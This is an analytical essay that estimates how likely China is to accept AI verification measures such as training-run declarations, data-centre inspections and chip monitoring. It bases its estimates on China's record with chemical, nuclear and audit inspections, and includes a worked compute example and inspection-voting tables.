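No government has yet presented China with draft rules for inspecting AI, so a forecast of its response has to start from what it has accepted in other fields. The table below gives a rough judgement of the chance that China would accept each measure by the end of 2031. These estimates assume that the United States would accept the same measure and that both governments want some kind of agreement.

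The second assumption is generous. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither government agreed to slow anything down at their September 2026 summit, and Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Confidence is higher where the precedent closely resembles the AI measure and other cases are consistent with it.

| Measure | Closest precedent | Chance that China accepts | Confidence |
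|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Missile-launch notices | Over 90%; agreed in principle in September 2026 | High |
| Binding declarations of large training runs | Chemical industry declarations | 55% | Moderate |
| Model tests by each country at home, to a shared standard | Chinese laboratories that analyse samples for the IAEA | 65% | Moderate |
| Foreign tests of unreleased models | American inspections of Chinese auditors | 15% | Low |
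| Visits to listed civilian data centres | Routine chemical inspections and nuclear safeguards | 50% | Moderate |
| Jointly designed monitors outside the chips | Test-ban monitoring stations | 35% | Low |
| Monitoring functions that the United States adds to chips | None that China has accepted | Under 5% | High |
| Visits on suspicion, after a vote | Test-ban inspections | 30% | Moderate |
| Visits on suspicion that go ahead unless a large majority objects | Chemical challenge inspections | 10% | Moderate |

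### Notices, declarations and tests

China can easily accept incident notices because it decides what to send. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) calls the new US-China channel a confidence-building measure, which is a voluntary step to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan notes that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement.

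China is less certain to use the channel in time. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says in the article that Chinese officials avoid talking to the United States until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An AI system attacking a network might leave only minutes to respond. The channel would work better if each government authorised a duty officer in advance to send a short message saying that an incident was accidental or under investigation.

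The record gives mixed evidence on whether China would declare its training runs. China has kept up its binding chemical declarations but stopped its voluntary plutonium reports. Its compliance would therefore depend heavily on whether the duty to declare was binding and whether American companies had the same duty. The declarations would probably be short. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, which could make it illegal for a Chinese company to tell foreigners much beyond a run's size, dates and location. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight, so declarations would be much more useful if there were independent evidence to check them against.

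China has already proposed a global standard for testing the cyber risks of AI models, so it could readily accept tests that its own evaluators ran at home. Letting foreigners test an unreleased model would be harder for it to accept. The 2022 audit deal shows that China can open confidential company files to American officials under pressure, but those files were not the product the companies sold. China would probably insist that any such test take place on Chinese machines, with staff from several countries, and that evaluators report only whether the model had crossed a few agreed danger thresholds.

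### Visits and monitoring equipment

Chinese officials know how to host routine inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that they can do so at hundreds of private sites. There is an even chance that China would accept data-centre inspections if an international inspectorate visited civilian sites a limited number of times a year. If the inspectors were American officials, the chance would be perhaps half as high. China gave American audit inspectors full access only after a US law put Chinese companies' shares at risk of a trading ban.

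Monitors outside the chips resemble the test-ban monitoring stations in China, which Chinese organisations operate and which took many years to start sending data. That precedent suggests China would eventually accept such monitors but long delay connecting them. Confidence in this is low because a sensor in a data centre would record a Chinese company's work rather than ground motion, which is what a seismometer in Lanzhou records.

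Given its reaction to Nvidia's chips, China is very unlikely to accept American monitoring functions. It might be more willing to accept checks on the location of imported chips if a neutral body carried them out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers three possible verifiers: the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, the exporters themselves and accredited outside auditors. China would probably object least to the auditors, since its 1988 safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA to check imported nuclear material on a supplier's behalf.

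The figures for visits on suspicion are low because China's position has changed. It accepted such visits when it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but it refused a similar rule for nuclear tests in 1996 and has shown no sign since of returning to its earlier position.

### A worked example: declaring every large training run

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks, describes an agreement that can be tested against this record. Training runs above a set amount of computing power would be illegal unless the US or Chinese government declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. The agreement would not limit how powerful a model could become, but it would give each government warning of what the other was building.

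Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A Chinese company plans a run of exactly that size on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and expects to use 40% of their capacity:

length of run = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The company would report the site, start date and expected length of the training run, and the number and type of chips. A monitor who knew how many chips were running, and for how long, could repeat the calculation and check whether the declared size was plausible.

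**What China would have to reveal.** Daley expects a monitor to want chip inventories, details of how the chips connect, records of their use, network traffic and information on the workload. American analysts could learn from this how quickly China can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even summary figures could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Records of breakdowns would be especially sensitive for China, because they would show how reliable Chinese chips were and so help Washington judge how well American export controls were working. Stored data might also reveal more in future, as analytical tools improve.

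China would receive the same information about American laboratories. Daley argues that a country that is behind may welcome such warning, while a country that is ahead and expects to stay there has little reason to give it. Washington might therefore be harder to persuade than Beijing.

In Daley's design, each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators to keep tamper-resistant records. A secretariat governed by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. China's record suggests it would let the secretariat schedule a limited number of visits to declared sites each year, but would want governments to decide on any visit elsewhere.

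If only the United States and China voted on inspections, with equal numbers of votes, a majority would need at least one vote from the country under suspicion. China might like this rule, but it would make the right to inspect almost worthless. Adding members from other countries would help. On a board with five American members, five Chinese members and five from other countries, the Americans could win a majority for a visit with three of the five outside votes.

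| Rule | Votes needed out of 15 | Outsiders the Americans must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Same proportion as the test ban | 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Two-thirds, as China first wanted for the test ban | 10 | All 5 |

China would probably ask that an inspection require ten votes and might settle for nine. A fixed quota of inspections could avoid the need for a vote. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven, and they failed to agree on a full ban. But inspections under a quota would not require a public accusation, and China has accepted yearly limits on both nuclear and chemical inspections.

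China would prefer to write its own list of data centres open to inspection and change it at will, as it does with nuclear plants. American negotiators could insist on a rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a site to be declared if its activity exceeds a set amount. China would almost certainly leave out military data centres, and the Pentagon would want to leave out its own. A large military training run could then go undeclared unless satellites spotted the building or chip inventories showed many chips missing.

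China's earlier agreements make its demands for managed access fairly predictable. Chinese officials could reject individual inspectors and would escort the rest. Company staff would operate the computers, and inspectors would read sensitive documents on site without taking copies. Any inspection software would show only whether the computation matched the declaration.

These terms allow useful inspection, but inspectors may arrive too late. Under the chemical treaty's rules for challenge inspections, about five days can pass between notice and entry, and by then the run in this example would be 17% complete. Under the delays that China proposed in the test-ban talks, which total up to 24 days, the run would be more than 80% complete. Daley cautions that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no advance warning.

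Strict secrecy terms could also weaken the agreement politically. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict the data it provides. The restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance, so opponents of the agreement demand deeper access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes monitoring channels that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what left the building. Nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile government's intelligence services.

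The threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improved. A model can also improve by using more computing power when it answers questions, without a new training run. China has wanted the OPCW to reach consensus before changing how it selects ordinary chemical plants for inspection, so it might want the same for changes to the threshold, which would let either country keep an outdated figure in place.

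### A joint paper by Chinese and Western experts

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve Chinese and Western experts published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on lessons from past cooperation, then consider how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. For example, "China will develop AI safely" is too vague to verify, and a checkable version would be "this data centre carried out no undeclared run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in May".

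China and the United States have cooperated on sensitive technical subjects before, in the weapons laboratory exchanges of the 1990s and at their joint nuclear security centre.

Shih and colleagues regard three approaches as complementary. One of them, oversight, generally relies on people and institutions, such as auditors who examine a developer's records. China's closest experience is with OPCW inspectors and American audit regulators, so it would probably accept oversight of civilian companies more easily than of laboratories that work for the army.

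Proof relies on mathematics. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, explains how one party can run an agreed program on its private data, show another party the result, and prove that the right program processed the right data without revealing the data. Dong likewise writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can prove something happened without disclosing a model's weights. The Chinese scheme for checking nuclear warheads has a similar aim. Proof fits China's concern for secrecy best, but it needs a trustworthy way to show that the data came from the right computer.

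Infrastructure covers the chips, networks and buildings that AI needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, considers it possible to verify activity in data centres within a few years, using special hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. The test-ban stations are the nearest Chinese precedent, and they suggest that Beijing would want Chinese staff to run the equipment and Chinese engineers to help design it.

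The joint paper shows that Chinese scholars can publicly explore verification with Western colleagues, but not that Beijing would accept any of the methods it discusses. The paper describes these methods as varying in maturity and still needing research, testing and discussions with officials and industry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification methods as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. Such research is therefore much more likely than any inspection that might follow from it.

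### Do the precedents transfer?

AI differs from the earlier technologies in several ways, and the differences do not all push the forecast in the same direction.

China was far weaker than its rivals when it negotiated over nuclear weapons, but it is a close competitor in AI. It should therefore have less to fear from a full count of each side's strength, which makes reciprocal openness, including equal declarations, more likely. It is also less willing to accept rules that others have written. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, are surely right that China would reject a deal that kept it permanently in second place, so a limit that would preserve an American lead is less likely.

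Private companies develop most advanced AI, as they make most industrial chemicals. This makes declarations and routine visits more likely, since Beijing already licenses its AI companies and has prepared chemical companies for inspectors. But it may make an agreement less likely, because American companies would fear for their trade secrets, as the drug industry did in the biological weapons talks. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles may matter before technical limits do.

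Because software is easy to copy, China is less likely to accept any measure that brings foreigners close to a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the largest models can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying easier to notice. This offers only modest protection, since a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Counting chips or measuring electricity does not create this risk, so the odds of China accepting those measures change little.

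AI's military value also makes inspection less likely. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to AsiaOne. If Chinese leaders come to see their best models as weapons, they will probably treat them more like warheads than like chemical plants. But Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. If Chan is right, Beijing would give up less by declaring its few largest training runs than many Americans assume.

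American control of leading chips is the hardest difference to judge. David Feith argues in a Hudson Institute analysis that China's best chips are falling further behind, partly because of export controls. That gives Washington something valuable to offer or withhold. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal, and the audit case suggests that a specific threat with a clear way to avoid it can work on China. But a threat to its chip supply would strengthen China's wish to make its own chips and confirm its suspicion that safety rules are a way to hold it back. Chip controls probably raise the chance of a bargain in the next few years and lower it later, as China becomes more self-sufficient.

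No AI treaty gives any country the privileges that nuclear-weapon states have under the NPT, so neither China nor the United States could claim a recognised right to inspect itself. This makes the Chemical Weapons Convention a better model than the 1988 safeguards agreement. It also makes China more likely to accept substantial inspection if the United States does, and less likely to accept any burden alone.

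### The case for optimism

Optimists can point out that China has accepted intrusive inspection when the rules were equal and it had something to gain. It opened its chemical industry to an international inspectorate and later gave American regulators complete audit files. AI could offer the same incentives, because China wants access to chips and markets and has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Cryptographic methods could also reduce what inspectors need to see. China also has officials who know how inspection works in the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, whose formal responsibilities include AI.

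The weakness in this argument is that China may be unable to gain the incentives without exposing its secrets. It gave up little military advantage by accepting chemical and audit inspections. With AI, the chips it most wants to buy would go into the data centres it would be most reluctant to open to inspectors. Cryptography would help inspectors check declared data centres without exposing secrets, but it cannot prove that there are no undeclared ones.

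### The case for pessimism

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would agree to AI limits in order to break them. They expect that American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that inspectors cannot usefully check model weights or computing time, because the same model can draft both a legal document and a phishing campaign. Their evidence that controls can be evaded includes a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They would rather use Western control of chipmaking to hold China back. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* more mildly concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing but sign nothing, because binding limits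 hurt the side that honours them.

This warning about undeclared sites is serious, but it fits China's behaviour poorly. Dodge and Hochberg say that China strongly prefers AI arms control, yet when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering". Their main historical examples of cheating are German and Soviet, whereas China has usually bargained for narrow duties or declined to join agreements, which lets it limit what inspectors see without breaking the rules. The US government also suspects China of outright breaches, but has not proved them publicly.

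A stronger argument for pessimism is that China could find inspection too dangerous even if it were entirely willing to keep an AI agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, explain that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also expose the other's weaknesses. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as they would in most large data centres. The best reply is that counting chips requires much less access than examining what they do, so a limited agreement might avoid the worst of the problem.

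### The case that the record is a poor guide

A sceptic could object that China's record with arms-control inspection is no guide to its stance on AI inspection. McKeon and Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguish the IAEA's checks on civilian activity within a country from the checks that rivals make on each other's weapons, and complain that writers on AI often move between the two without distinguishing them. Nearly all the arms-control inspectors that China has hosted came from international bodies and mostly visited civilian sites, while a US-China AI agreement could well involve rivals checking each other. China's foreign policy has also changed. Meier and Staack write that Beijing has abandoned its earlier restraint and now shapes the global security order. China once wanted admission to international institutions but now founds its own, so it may behave differently than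 it did in the past.

These objections justify the wide uncertainty in the forecasts, especially for monitoring equipment and foreign model tests, but the record is still useful because some of China's preferences have survived its rise. In 1996 it wanted shared instruments, protection from rivals' intelligence-gathering and a political decision before any inspection prompted by suspicion. Its 2025 terms for verifying nuclear disarmament again gave control to governments that decide by consensus. China's official statements on AI also offer little evidence, since they barely mention foreign inspectors. A practice visit to one data centre in each country would be more informative than the record or the statements, and the two governments could arrange it without a treaty.
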